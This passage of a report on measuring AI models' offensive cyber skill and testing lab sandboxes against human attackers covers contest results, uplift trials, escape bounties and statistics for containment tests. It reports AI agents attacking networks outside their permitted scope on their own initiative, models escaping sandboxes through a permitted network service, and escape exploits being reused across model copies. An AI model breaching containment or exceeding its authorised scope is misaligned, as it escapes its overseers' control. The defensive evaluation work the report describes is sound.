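The severity weight *W* is 8 for a critical flaw, 5 for high, 3 for medium, 2 for low and 1 for informational. Complexity *TC* depends on how hard the flaw was to detect (*DC*) and to exploit (*EC*). It equals *DC* + *EC* if the entrant exploited the flaw, and *DC* − 0.2 × *EC* if the entrant only confirmed that it existed. For example, a critical flaw with *DC* = 4 and *EC* = 5 earns 17 points if exploited and 11 if only confirmed.

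These are the top four entrants, the lowest-scoring professional, and three agents that all used GPT-5:

| Entrant | Findings | Valid | Severity | Complexity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional 1 | 13 | 100% | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| Professional 2 | 8 | 100% | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| Professional 4 | 13 | 100% | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
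| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| Professional 7 | 3 | 100% | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall, beating nine of the ten professionals. The scoring formula is somewhat arbitrary, but the result doesn't depend much on it, since this version also came second on severity alone and third on both complexity and the number of valid findings. The sample is a larger concern, because there were ten people and one run of each agent, and the winning professional had studied the network from outside before the timed test began.

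GPT-5 beat five of the ten professionals when run with the ARTEMIS scaffold, two with Codex and none with CyAgent. The same model could therefore rank quite differently against humans depending on its scaffold. Testing on CTF tasks would not have revealed this effect. GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the Cybench tasks with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. They think ARTEMIS helps mainly with planning and keeping track of a large target, which short challenges hardly test.

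The professionals and the agents missed different things. Eight of the ten professionals found a flaw that let them take control of Windows machines through a graphical web page. ARTEMIS struggled with the graphical interface, reported some minor problems with the same software and moved on. It also reported some failed logins as successful because it misread the server's response. But both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that none of the professionals got into. Modern browsers wouldn't load the server's page, so the professionals gave up, while ARTEMIS was working from the command line and didn't need a browser.

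Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS hints of varying strength about four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed. It found each flaw at least once. They conclude that it had struggled to recognise where to look, not to carry out the attack. Similarly, a hint roughly doubled Claude Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks in SandboxEscapeBench.

The ten-hour limit probably favoured the agents, since most penetration tests last a week or two and the best professionals were more likely than ARTEMIS to build on a first success. The university's staff also knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones are better at using graphical interfaces and at long tasks, so the results are best read as a minimum for what an agent could do by late 2026.

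### AISI's simulated networks

AISI's cyber ranges are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. They are more repeatable than a live network and much longer than a CTF challenge. In The Last Ones, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours, the goal is to steal protected data from an internal database. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports the first complete solution, which Mythos Preview achieved in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview also finished AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts.

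Both of those ranges had a planted route through a weakly defended network. Zero Energy, the harder range that OpenAI's Astra models beat, did not. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, included many standard defences and left the models to find their own way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards disabled. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

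| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

The five hours in Constantin's title was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that some reports compared building a test with passing it when they set this run against the five months AISI spent building the range. AISI timed no human attackers on Zero Energy, so its strongest result has no human time to compare with. The Last Ones does have an estimate of human time in hours, but it is an easier network.

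A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. This makes the result weaker evidence that they could break into a company from outside. The mistake matters less for containment, because a confined model already starts inside. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security staff watching, whereas a laboratory's sandbox might well have both.

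### The attacker grades these results support

By the end of 2025, models had passed OC1, RAND's grade for amateurs. An amateur could not expect to finish 25th in the ASIS qualifier or to outscore nine professionals on a real network.

The ARTEMIS study supports comparing models with OC2's lone professional, but only over ten hours, while OC2 allows several weeks. Zero Energy partly makes up for this limit, because it required the models to find an unplanned route through a hardened network, and the better model usually did so in less than a day. At $168 a run, OC2's $10,000 would pay for about 60 attempts. It seems reasonable to treat the strongest models of late 2026 as having at least OC2-level technical skill when their safeguards are off.

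The evidence for OC3 is much thinner. None of these tests compared a model with a team of ten professionals or lasted for months. The best evidence about harder targets comes from Irregular's FrontierCyber test, in which models try to find zero-days. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges and none of the elite ones, so some of the test is still beyond the model's ability. But it solved only 30% of the medium challenges, which suggests that Irregular's difficulty ratings don't predict very well which tasks models will find harder. No one has worked out which human attackers could solve the elite challenges.

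A result of "at least OC2" is a lower bound on the model's skill, but a laboratory choosing a sandbox needs an upper bound. If the laboratory treats the result as "OC2" and builds isolation that withstands OC3, it will appear to have a margin of one grade. The model may already be at OC3 or above, which would leave no margin, and neither a contest rank nor a perfect score on Zero Energy would reveal this.

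## What human uplift studies measure

In an uplift study, researchers give some people access to an AI system, set them the same tasks as people without it, and compare the results. This comparison is useful to a laboratory worried about an employee or intruder who has a capable model's help, but much less useful for judging what the model could do alone.

### Uplift and solo skill

Let *p*₀ be the probability that a person of some stated skill completes a task without AI, and *p*₁ the probability that a similar person completes it with AI. The uplift is

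*U* = *p*₁ − *p*₀.

The formula for uplift doesn't include the probability that the model completes the task alone. Suppose an expert can solve half of a set of tasks and a model can solve exactly the same half. The expert gains nothing from the model, so the uplift is zero, even though the model is as good as the expert. A model that can't solve any of the tasks alone could still produce a large uplift by supplying one fact that people tend to lack.

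Uplift moves a person up the scale of attacker grades, but more in some respects than in others. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* compares an attacker's resources to the rungs of a ladder. Some rungs, such as money, infrastructure and access, are already in place, and AI adds others. A novice with a good model may gain expertise and save time, but has the same budget and access as before.

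AISI's labels rate the tasks that a model completes alone, not uplift, which is how much the model helps its users. CyberScoop confused the two when it reported, based on AISI's test results, that Claude Mythos Preview had raised the ceiling for non-experts and apprentice-level users.

Researchers need to test people alone, people with the model, and the model alone to separate the model's own ability from the help it gives people. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) did this for biology and added a group of human experts. An expert group helps with calibration because it shows how far the model raises a novice's performance relative to an expert's.

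### The RAND trial

The idea of testing hackers with and without AI is a few years old. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) describes a June 2023 experiment in which people with varying experience attempted hacking exercises using either ChatGPT or search engines. AISI later commissioned RAND to run a randomised controlled trial, which took place between September 2025 and January 2026.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) studied 157 people, some novices and some with more technical skill. Half had no access to AI, and the other half had access to models including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tasks covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws, and included three attack chains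 that participants had to complete from start to finish.

AI's effects on completing a whole chain were mostly statistically insignificant. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

Novices gained most on the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, more than it helped them throughout. Help at the start does little for the final result if the later steps stay hard. For example, if a novice has a 60% chance of completing each of five steps, the chance of finishing all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Using AI to raise the chance on the first step to 90% increases this only to about 12%, while raising it to 75% on every step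 triples it to about 24%.

Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though these differences were also not statistically significant. The ratios exclude everyone who failed. If AI helped some weaker participants finish slowly when they would otherwise have given up, the ratios understate how much time it saved.

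Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the uplift from commercial products with their safeguards on. A laboratory employee using an internal model without safeguards would probably get more help.

### How 18 points can be insignificant

If the two skill tiers were about equal in size, each of the four groups had about 39 people. The standard error of a difference between two success rates is

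SE = √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*₀ ),

where *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the group sizes. With 39 people in each group and success rates near 50%, this is

√(0.25/39 + 0.25/39) ≈ 0.113.

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 22 points. An uplift of 18 points therefore has an interval from −4 to 40, so the true effect could be zero or twice the estimate. Success rates near 50% give the widest interval. If the rates averaged 20%, the margin would be about 17 points, and an uplift of 18 would be barely significant.

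The evidence that novices gain more than technical people is weaker still. The two uplifts differ by 13 points, but the margin of error on that difference is about 31 points because it combines the random error of all four groups. At these success rates, a trial would need about 120 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true 18-point effect, and nearly 1,600 in each group for a 5-point effect.

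Because a statistically insignificant result is not evidence of safety, a cautious laboratory should plan for an uplift near the top of the interval, here about 40 points. The near-total failure on the harder chains is more reassuring in one way, because these people still could not carry out the attacks with these chatbots and eight hours to work. But it gives little indication of how close they came.

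### Agents replace the chatbot

RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later it published a retest of the same challenges, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the challenges to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6, instead of human participants. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

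The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the researchers intervened only to deal with hung processes. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same. They didn't test this on novices, but it seems a reasonable inference. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* similarly notes that an operator can get better results from an agent by giving it more tokens, which takes no particular technical skill.

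The low cost may be a slight underestimate, because in at least one case a model used progress that another model had already made on the target, which saved time and money. The targets also had no active defenders.

A person using a chatbot has to understand its advice, carry it out and describe what happened. An agent such as Claude Code does all of this itself. People who can hand over the whole task should succeed at least about as often as the model does alone, because their lack of skill no longer limits it. For a novice who would otherwise fail, the uplift is then roughly the model's solo success rate. This suggests that novice uplift on the harder chains rose from almost nothing to nearly 100 percentage points.

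The models were also newer, so it's unclear from the retest how much of the change came from using an agent. The trial's result was out of date before RAND published it, since the retest reflects what models could do in April 2026. A laboratory that had chosen weak isolation because people with AI couldn't complete these attacks would have had to reconsider within months.

### The same models with and without people

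*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* helps to separate the effect of the agent from that of the model. The researchers ran a 24-hour university CTF with 17 new challenges, and 41 of the 95 contestants joined the study. All 41 could use a chat assistant with three Claude models. The study can't estimate uplift because it had no group without AI, but the researchers also ran four agents on the same challenges with the same three models.

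The best agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 12 challenges and scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place. This took about four hours of running time and cost $95. The agents had up to three attempts at each challenge, which is a real advantage, but most human teams did worse with access to the same model and a full day to work.

Judging from the chat logs, this may be because many participants were acting as a slow relay between the model and the computer. The most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". When the model suggested a command, participants typically came back with the output 23 seconds later, and they rejected fewer than 1% of its suggestions.

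Participants who reported more experience with AI succeeded in 62% of their exchanges with the assistant, compared with 27% for those with little experience. An uplift trial therefore partly measures how well its participants use AI, and its result could change as people get more practice, even if the model stays the same.

A small amount of human help can matter even when the agent is better than most people. The best agent's developers went back to the five challenges it had failed and let a person step in. They solved two more, which raised the score to 5,700 and would have won the contest. On one challenge, the agent had spent its whole budget trying to start a graphical program on a machine with no display, and a person told it to try something else. This wasn't a fair contest entry, since the developers knew where the agent had failed.

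### A randomised trial with an agent

A more recent trial gave people an agent from the start. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, recruited 40 people and paired them mainly by penetration testing experience. One person in each pair, chosen at random, could use Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which the researchers chose partly because it rarely refuses during authorised testing. Everyone had eight hours to attack their own copy of a test network. Participants could directly reach only the outer part of the network, and had to break into it before they could attack the internal machines.

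They earned points for each valid finding, with the same severity weights as in the ARTEMIS study of professional testers. Yu and colleagues also ran the agent once without a person.

| Result | 20 people without AI | 20 people with AI | Agent alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Mean number of valid findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Findings on internal machines | 3 of 20 people | 13 of 20 people | None |
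| Any testing outside the permitted scope | 2 of 20 people | 15 of 20 people | Yes |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. If AI made no difference, a result at least this lopsided would occur about once in 2,500 trials. The share of people who reached internal machines was 50 percentage points higher with AI, with a margin of about 26 points if we ignore the pairing. Yu and colleagues got a clear result with a quarter as many people as RAND because the effect was much larger. The agent probably accounts for much of the difference, but the model was also newer and less likely to refuse. Counting each finding also gives more information about people who don't complete an attack.

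The agent alone beat the average score of the people it helped, but it never got into the internal network. It kept collecting findings in one application, whereas one participant in a similar position told it to try a different target and got further. A single run is weak evidence, but it illustrates how a person and an agent together can do something neither does reliably alone, which a laboratory that tested only the agent would have missed.

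The highest score in the trial, 158, came from a participant without AI, while the best score with AI was 135.

The out-of-scope testing bears more directly on containment. People with AI made 505 attempts on targets outside the permitted scope, compared with eight by people without it. Four participants accounted for most of the 505, but the difference remains without them. In some cases the agent found a forbidden network and began testing it without being told to, although its instructions stated the limits. In another, it suggested a forbidden target and treated the participant's selection of it from a list as permission. Having a person in charge did not keep the agent within scope, and Yu and colleagues recommend enforcing the limits with network controls.

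### Which attackers gain most

RAND's trial hinted that novices gain more than skilled people, but other evidence suggests the opposite. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports large gains for experienced teams in the NeuroGrid contest and weaker outcomes for less skilled ones. The contest did not assign AI to teams at random, so the teams that used it may have differed in other ways. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* reports that coding assistants mostly help criminals who are already skilled, because the tools still take skill to use.

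These findings may all be right, but for different tools. Anthropic found that higher-risk attackers differ from others in the software they build around a model, which lets the model carry out several stages of an attack with little human input. Building this software takes skill, so it favours experts. A ready-made agent gives everyone much of the same software, and would presumably help novices more. An uplift figure used for calibration therefore needs to be reported with the tool, as well as the model and the kind of person.

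### Asking experts to estimate uplift

Trials are slow, and they can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) instead asked experts to estimate uplift from benchmark results. They used a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss them and then estimate again.

Nine of the 43 experts approached took part. The scenario was a ransomware attack on a small company by a criminal group at RAND's OC3 level. The experts had to assume that an AI could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty from either Cybench or BountyBench, a set of real vulnerabilities. They estimated the chance of success at each step of the attack, the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. For each, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence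 that the true value was within that range.

Murray and colleagues define uplift as a ratio, and distinguish three kinds:

- Efficacy uplift is the probability that an attack succeeds with AI, divided by the probability without it.
- Volume uplift is the number of attackers times the number of attempts each makes, with AI, divided by the same product without it.
- Target uplift is the ability to attack larger and better-defended victims, and has no simple formula.

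The same uplift can look large as a ratio but small as a difference. If the chance of success rises from 1% to 4%, the efficacy uplift is fourfold, but the difference is three percentage points. The ratio is more useful for estimating total harm across many attacks, and the difference for judging whether a particular person is likely to succeed.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and this gap widened as the hypothetical AI became more capable. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the figure without it, perhaps because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Murray and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but some of its quantities were up to 70% lower, and the increase in total risk based on human estimates could be more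 than ten times the increase based on Claude's. Murray and colleagues used only simulated experts for their other eight scenarios, and they advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

Containment depends more on the probabilities than on the number of criminals, and the probability estimates are the better-behaved ones. The bigger problem is that Cybench and BountyBench scores measure what an AI does without human help. To estimate uplift from them, an expert has to imagine how people will use the AI, and someone who pictured a chatbot in 2025 would have given estimates that were much too low for an agent in 2026. Agreement among experts doesn't prevent this error if they all picture the same tool.

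### Uplift and the choice of isolation

Uplift data are most useful for planning against an insider. An employee who is allowed to use a powerful model, and who knows how its sandbox works, could ask the model to help steal its weights or open a route to the internet. The sandbox then has to withstand the employee and the model working together. A trial in which people like the laboratory's own staff use the model without safeguards would be a fair way to grade their combined skill. The same reasoning applies to an outsider who has gained access to the model.

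The success rate with AI, *p*₁, is the number to use, because the uplift can be misleading. A professional who improves from 80% to 85% gains only 5 points but is far more dangerous than a novice who gains 18 points and succeeds a quarter of the time.

An uplift trial can't put an upper limit on what a model can do unattended. People with AI may fail because they prompt it badly, run out of time or stop too soon, but these problems don't limit a model that works alone for days or in many copies. OpenAI's models had no human help when they got out in July 2026. Testing the model alone can't put an upper limit on what a person and a model can do together either, as the trial by Yu and colleagues suggests. A laboratory needs both kinds of test, and should base its level of isolation on whichever gives the higher grade.

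Uplift trials are also too slow to keep up with new models. RAND's took about eight months from the first participants to publication. AISI estimates that the length of hacking task that models can reliably complete doubles every 4.7 months, so it would more than triple in that time. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 practitioners about such problems, and the solutions they describe include standard task libraries and evaluation software with tracked versions. With a fixed set of tasks, a laboratory could reuse its results for people without AI, which should change slowly, and repeat only the half of the trial with AI when a new model or agent appears. This would lose some of the protection of random assignment, but that matters less when the effect is as large as 50 points.

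## Testing an isolation setup with human attackers

A laboratory that has graded its model still needs to grade its sandbox, which it can do by testing it against human attackers. It can borrow practices from product certification, security testing and AI evaluation.

### Running the trial

The laboratory first records every software version, setting, network rule and alarm, then changes nothing until the trial ends. It should also look for simple mistakes before paying experts to find them. InfoQ (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's testing partners accidentally gave models internet access, so the models needed no sophisticated escape. It also reports that Anthropic is working with METR to audit its own evaluation environments.

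Testers then start where the model would, with the ability to run code inside the sandbox and the same privileges, tools, network services and documents. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for comparing AI systems with people, similarly recommends that participants in human baselines get the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI. Its advice to recruit a representative sample of educated adults doesn't apply here, because hardly any of them could attack a sandbox.

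People may also need time to prepare, since a model can read a lot of documentation in minutes. For *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with experts at designing experiments, the researchers paid each of 24 experts to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours first. At least two experts attempted each task with equal time and computing budgets, and the best attempt became the baseline. Using the best attempt makes sense for containment too, because a single escape means the containment has failed.

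The laboratory should base the length of the trial on the kind of attacker it wants to imitate. Under EN 17640, a 2022 European standard titled *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products*, an organisation that certifies products first chooses the attack potential (the Common Criteria measure of an attacker's effort) that a product must resist. It then selects evaluation tasks to match and sets parameters such as the number of days for each. The standard specifies what evaluators need to know for every task, and requires penetration testing only at the highest of its three assurance levels.

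EN 17640 also warns that a fixed-time scheme is unlikely to suit Moderate and High attack potential, because evaluators would probably need detailed documentation to match such attackers. The expert in the earlier hypervisor example, who worked for nearly three months, was a Moderate attacker. A two-week trial can imitate that expert only if the testers get something to make up for the shorter time, such as source code and a briefing from the engineers.

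To make up for limited time, RAND's specification for testing at SL3, the level meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, gives an elite outside team substantial funding, the system's design and code, and employee credentials. The team can also ask for any further access that would let it test a different part of the system. It should have a proven record of finding and exploiting flaws, and typically includes people from places like Google's Project Zero.

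Under the same specification, the team attacks each independent layer of defence separately, and if one layer fails, the whole setup counts as having failed. For a sandbox, some testers could start inside the container while others start with full control of the virtual machine, as if the container had already failed. This way, the team tests the second layer even if it can't break the first.

The laboratory should record who the testers were. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, asks for the number of human participants, their qualifications, how evaluators recruited them and how their conditions differed from the model's. Few evaluators publish this much. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks for models that interpret images. Forty-nine had a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. Converting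 a baseline into an attacker grade requires the time limit, because time is part of the grade.

Attackers' pay should depend partly on success. In pilot studies for *ChatBench* (2025), people answered maths questions more accurately when rewarded for correct answers in 19 of 27 comparisons, though the improvement was generally small. Professional hackers have a stronger reason to hold back, because someone who finds an escape worth $250,000 elsewhere is unlikely to hand it over for the flat $2,000 that Lin and colleagues paid each of their ten professionals.

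The laboratory defines what counts as a successful escape before anyone starts. The Zero Day Initiative's rules for Pwn2Own, a hacking contest, require anyone attacking a virtual machine to start inside it and run code of their choice on the host or in the hypervisor. A laboratory needs a broader definition, because OpenAI's models got out in July 2026 through a permitted network service without breaking their virtual machines. Any contact with a system outside the permitted list should count as an escape. The laboratory should also decide in advance which result would support which claim, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends for test scores.

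Partial progress is worth recording too, because a sandbox that four testers crashed but nobody escaped is probably weaker than one on which nobody made any progress. Microsoft's bounty for flaws in its hypervisor, Hyper-V, suggests a scale for this progress. A virtual machine escape earns $250,000 with a working exploit and between $50,000 and $200,000 without one. Leaking information from the host earns $5,000 to $25,000, and crashing it earns $5,000 to $15,000.

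Some testers will run out of time before they escape. If the limit is 80 hours, the laboratory knows only that these testers need more than 80 hours, which statisticians call a censored observation. The laboratory should record whether each of them still had promising leads or had given up.

The result applies only to the configuration that the testers attacked. A new kernel, hypervisor or network service calls for at least a partial retest. Under EN 17640, results about a manufacturer's development process can usually be up to two years old, but that limit is far too long for a sandbox that operators patch every few days.

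### What a clean result is worth

Suppose *n* testers of the same grade attack independently, and each has a probability *p* of escaping within the time limit. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%:

*p*ₘₐₓ = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Testers, all unsuccessful | 95% upper bound on each tester's chance of escape |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
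| 12 | 22% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A sandbox that lets out one in five skilled testers would still hold twelve out of twelve about 7% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the escape rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without an escape, more than any laboratory is likely to run with skilled people.

The risk of escape grows with the number of attempts the model gets. By the earlier formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts. The bound comes from solving the same equation for *p*, so after *n* clean trials, the evidence is still compatible with a 95% chance of escape for an attacker who gets *n* attempts.

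To keep the chance of any escape below 5%, the laboratory needs about 58 times as many clean trials as the model will have attempts:

*n* = *k* × ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58*k*.

For 300 attempts, that is about 17,500 trials. Human testing alone can't support such a claim. The laboratory has to limit the number of attempts, for example by stopping the model and investigating after the first suspicious crash, or find other evidence that the design is sound.

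Both formulas assume independent attempts, so a clean result is less informative when the testers are correlated. Twelve colleagues who learned the same methods and use the same tools may all overlook the same flaw. If they would all do exactly the same thing, they count as one tester, and the upper bound is 95%.

Correlation between the model's attempts, by contrast, lowers the risk of an escape. Suppose that one sandbox in ten has a flaw, and that each attempt on a flawed sandbox succeeds 10% of the time. The average chance per attempt is still 1%, but 300 attempts on the same sandbox lead to an escape only about 10% of the time, because nine sandboxes in ten have no flaw.

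Suppose twelve testers attack one of these sandboxes, each with the same 10% chance of finding a flaw if there is one. If they all fail, the probability that the sandbox has a flaw drops from 10% to about 3%. But a model with 300 attempts would almost certainly find the flaw if it exists, so the probability that the model escapes is also about 3%.

If three of the twelve testers are elite and nine are ordinary, the 22% upper bound applies to the group's average success rate. The bound for elite attackers is 63%, because only three were tested. Laboratories should therefore calculate a separate bound for each skill grade. Unequal chances of success matter less for the model's own attempts, provided the attempts are independent. If ten attempts each have a 30% chance and 290 have none, the average is still 1%, and the chance of at least one success is about 97%, compared with about 95% if all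 300 had a 1% chance.

None of these calculations extends the result beyond the time limit. If an escape takes an expert three months of work, 299 experts with two weeks each would probably all fail. The 1% bound would be correct for attackers with two weeks but be weak evidence about an attacker with three months.

### Bounties and contests

Elite testers are scarce, but many already attack common isolation software for prize money. Pwn2Own contestants bring exploits they have prepared for flaws the vendor doesn't know about. Google's *Virtual Escape; Real Reward* (2024) announced kvmCTF, a programme for attacking KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. The format differs from Pwn2Own's in that participants book time inside a virtual machine in a laboratory and attack the host (SecurityWeek, *Google Offering $250,000 for Full VM Escape*). Through kernelCTF, Google also pays for exploits of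 the Linux kernel, which containers share with their host. The maximum reward was $133,337 at launch (Google, 2023).

These are the top payments for an escape:

| Target | Programme | Top payment |
|---|---|---|
| Docker Engine or containerd (container software) | Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 | $60,000 |
| Firecracker | Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 | $100,000 |
| KVM | Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 | $50,000, plus $50,000 for reaching a second virtual machine |
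| KVM | kvmCTF | $250,000 |
| VMware ESXi | Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 | $150,000, plus $50,000 for reaching a second virtual machine |
| Hyper-V | Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 | $250,000 |
| Hyper-V | Microsoft's bounty | $250,000 |

A target can survive a contest without facing everyone who could break it. At Pwn2Own in May 2026, a STARLabs researcher earned $200,000 for escaping from ESXi and reaching a second virtual machine, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Find 47 Zero-Days at Pwn2Own Berlin* (2026). Security Point Break (2026) reports that STARLabs was the only team to win a hypervisor prize, so the KVM and Hyper-V prizes apparently went unclaimed.

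Less than two months later, Google paid $250,000 for an escape from KVM (Ars Technica, *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes*, 2026). The flaw was 16 years old (University of Wisconsin–Madison, *Cybersecurity Announcement*, 2026), so anyone who judged KVM by its record during those years would have missed it.

ESXi is a similar case. The first ESXi exploits at Pwn2Own came in 2025, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* (2026), and SecurityWeek reports that they earned $150,000 and $112,500. But criminals or spies may have been able to escape from ESXi well before that. Mishcon de Reya's *VMware ESXi zero-day exploits* (2026) describes an attacker's ESXi escape toolkit with timestamps from February 2024, more than a year before VMware disclosed the flaws.

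Contest rules also keep some successes from being counted. A Pwn2Own target closes after its first winner. For one of Google's kernelCTF targets, only the first submission for each long-term kernel version is eligible. TyphoonPwn 2026 closed its Linux category after three winners, so the contestant drawn eighth, who had used AI to find a flaw and build an exploit, never got a turn (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched*). The number of prizes is therefore a minimum for the number of people who could have won one.

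Contestants at Pwn2Own can also fail because they run out of time. They get three attempts of ten minutes each, all within half an hour. In *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, Childs (2026) reports that a second ESXi contestant couldn't get an exploit working in the time allowed. That contestant may have prepared for months, and the exploit might have worked the next day.

Bounties attract only people who expect them to be worth the effort. Suppose a researcher would give up $60,000 of other income to spend three months attacking a hypervisor. A $250,000 bounty is worth pursuing if the chance of success is above

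60,000 / 250,000 = 24%.

A bounty can therefore go unclaimed even if one such attempt in five would break the hypervisor. Pwn2Own's basic prize for KVM is $50,000, excluding the bonus for reaching a second virtual machine. With that prize, the researcher would lose money even if success were certain, and anyone who had an exploit could get five times as much from Google.

Finally, the rules often exclude routes that a model could use. Microsoft's bounty assumes that the virtual machine is on a separate network from the host, and it generally excludes attacks on the host's network services. A good record under those rules is evidence about the hypervisor, but not about the proxy or download service that a laboratory puts beside it.

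### Exploit prices as a measure of strength

The price of an exploit on the open market can also substitute for testers. RAND gives a range of $10,000 to $2.5 million for individual zero-days. For virtual machine escapes, SecurityWeek's *Zerodium Offers $500,000 for VMware ESXi, Microsoft Hyper-V Exploits* reports that a broker offered up to $500,000 in 2019, raised from $200,000 for ESXi. An offer doesn't show that anyone sold an exploit at that price. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) collects about 150 prices from brokers' lists, court records, leaks and government contracts, and groups them by the quality of the evidence.

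Escape prices are only a rough guide to which attackers a hypervisor can withstand. Most of the prices above are between $50,000 and $500,000, which is more than the $10,000 budget of an OC2 operation and less than the $1 million budget of an OC3 operation. On price alone, a hypervisor with no other defences would withstand OC2 and fall to OC3. RAND's experts roughly agree, since they rated individual zero-days as much more feasible for OC3 than for OC2.

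The conversion fails for attackers who already have the exploit. RAND objects to estimates of this kind because states build up tools and use them many times, so the marginal cost of an attack is far below the full cost of developing it. If an exploit costs $500,000 to develop and $5,000 each time an operator uses it, the average cost over 50 operations is

500,000 / 50 + 5,000 = $15,000,

and the cost of the next operation is only $5,000. Each use does carry some risk that a defender will discover the flaw, which is a hidden cost. But exploits can last a long time. RAND cites earlier research in which the median time between an exploit developer finding a zero-day and an outsider finding it was five years.

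The objection also applies to models, because once one copy of a model has found an escape and saved it where others can read it, the next copy can reuse it with almost no effort.

AI is also changing exploit prices. Margin Research's *Introducing the Half-Day* (2026) argues that an unknown flaw is no longer a pure zero-day if it is in software that AI systems now search routinely, because someone else may soon find it. An exploit for such a flaw is less exclusive and so less valuable. If prices fall, it may be partly because buyers expect exploits to stop working sooner. A laboratory can't easily separate this effect from a drop in the effort needed to find a flaw, and a price from 2019 is probably a poor guide to either.

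Bounties and prices are still useful as upper limits on how secure a setup can be. If someone openly pays $60,000 for container escapes and receives them, a laboratory shouldn't claim that its containers withstand an attacker with a million dollars. An unclaimed bounty or a high price is much weaker evidence that a setup is secure.

### How trials go wrong

Errors in a trial can make a sandbox look stronger or weaker than it is:

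| Problem | Measured strength compared with the truth |
|---|---|
| Testers have less access than the model, such as fewer privileges or no internal documents | Too high |
| The laboratory treats failure in a short trial as evidence about long attacks | Too high |
| The laboratory overestimates the testers' grade | Too high |
| Testers get a flat fee, or a reward below the exploit's market price | Too high |
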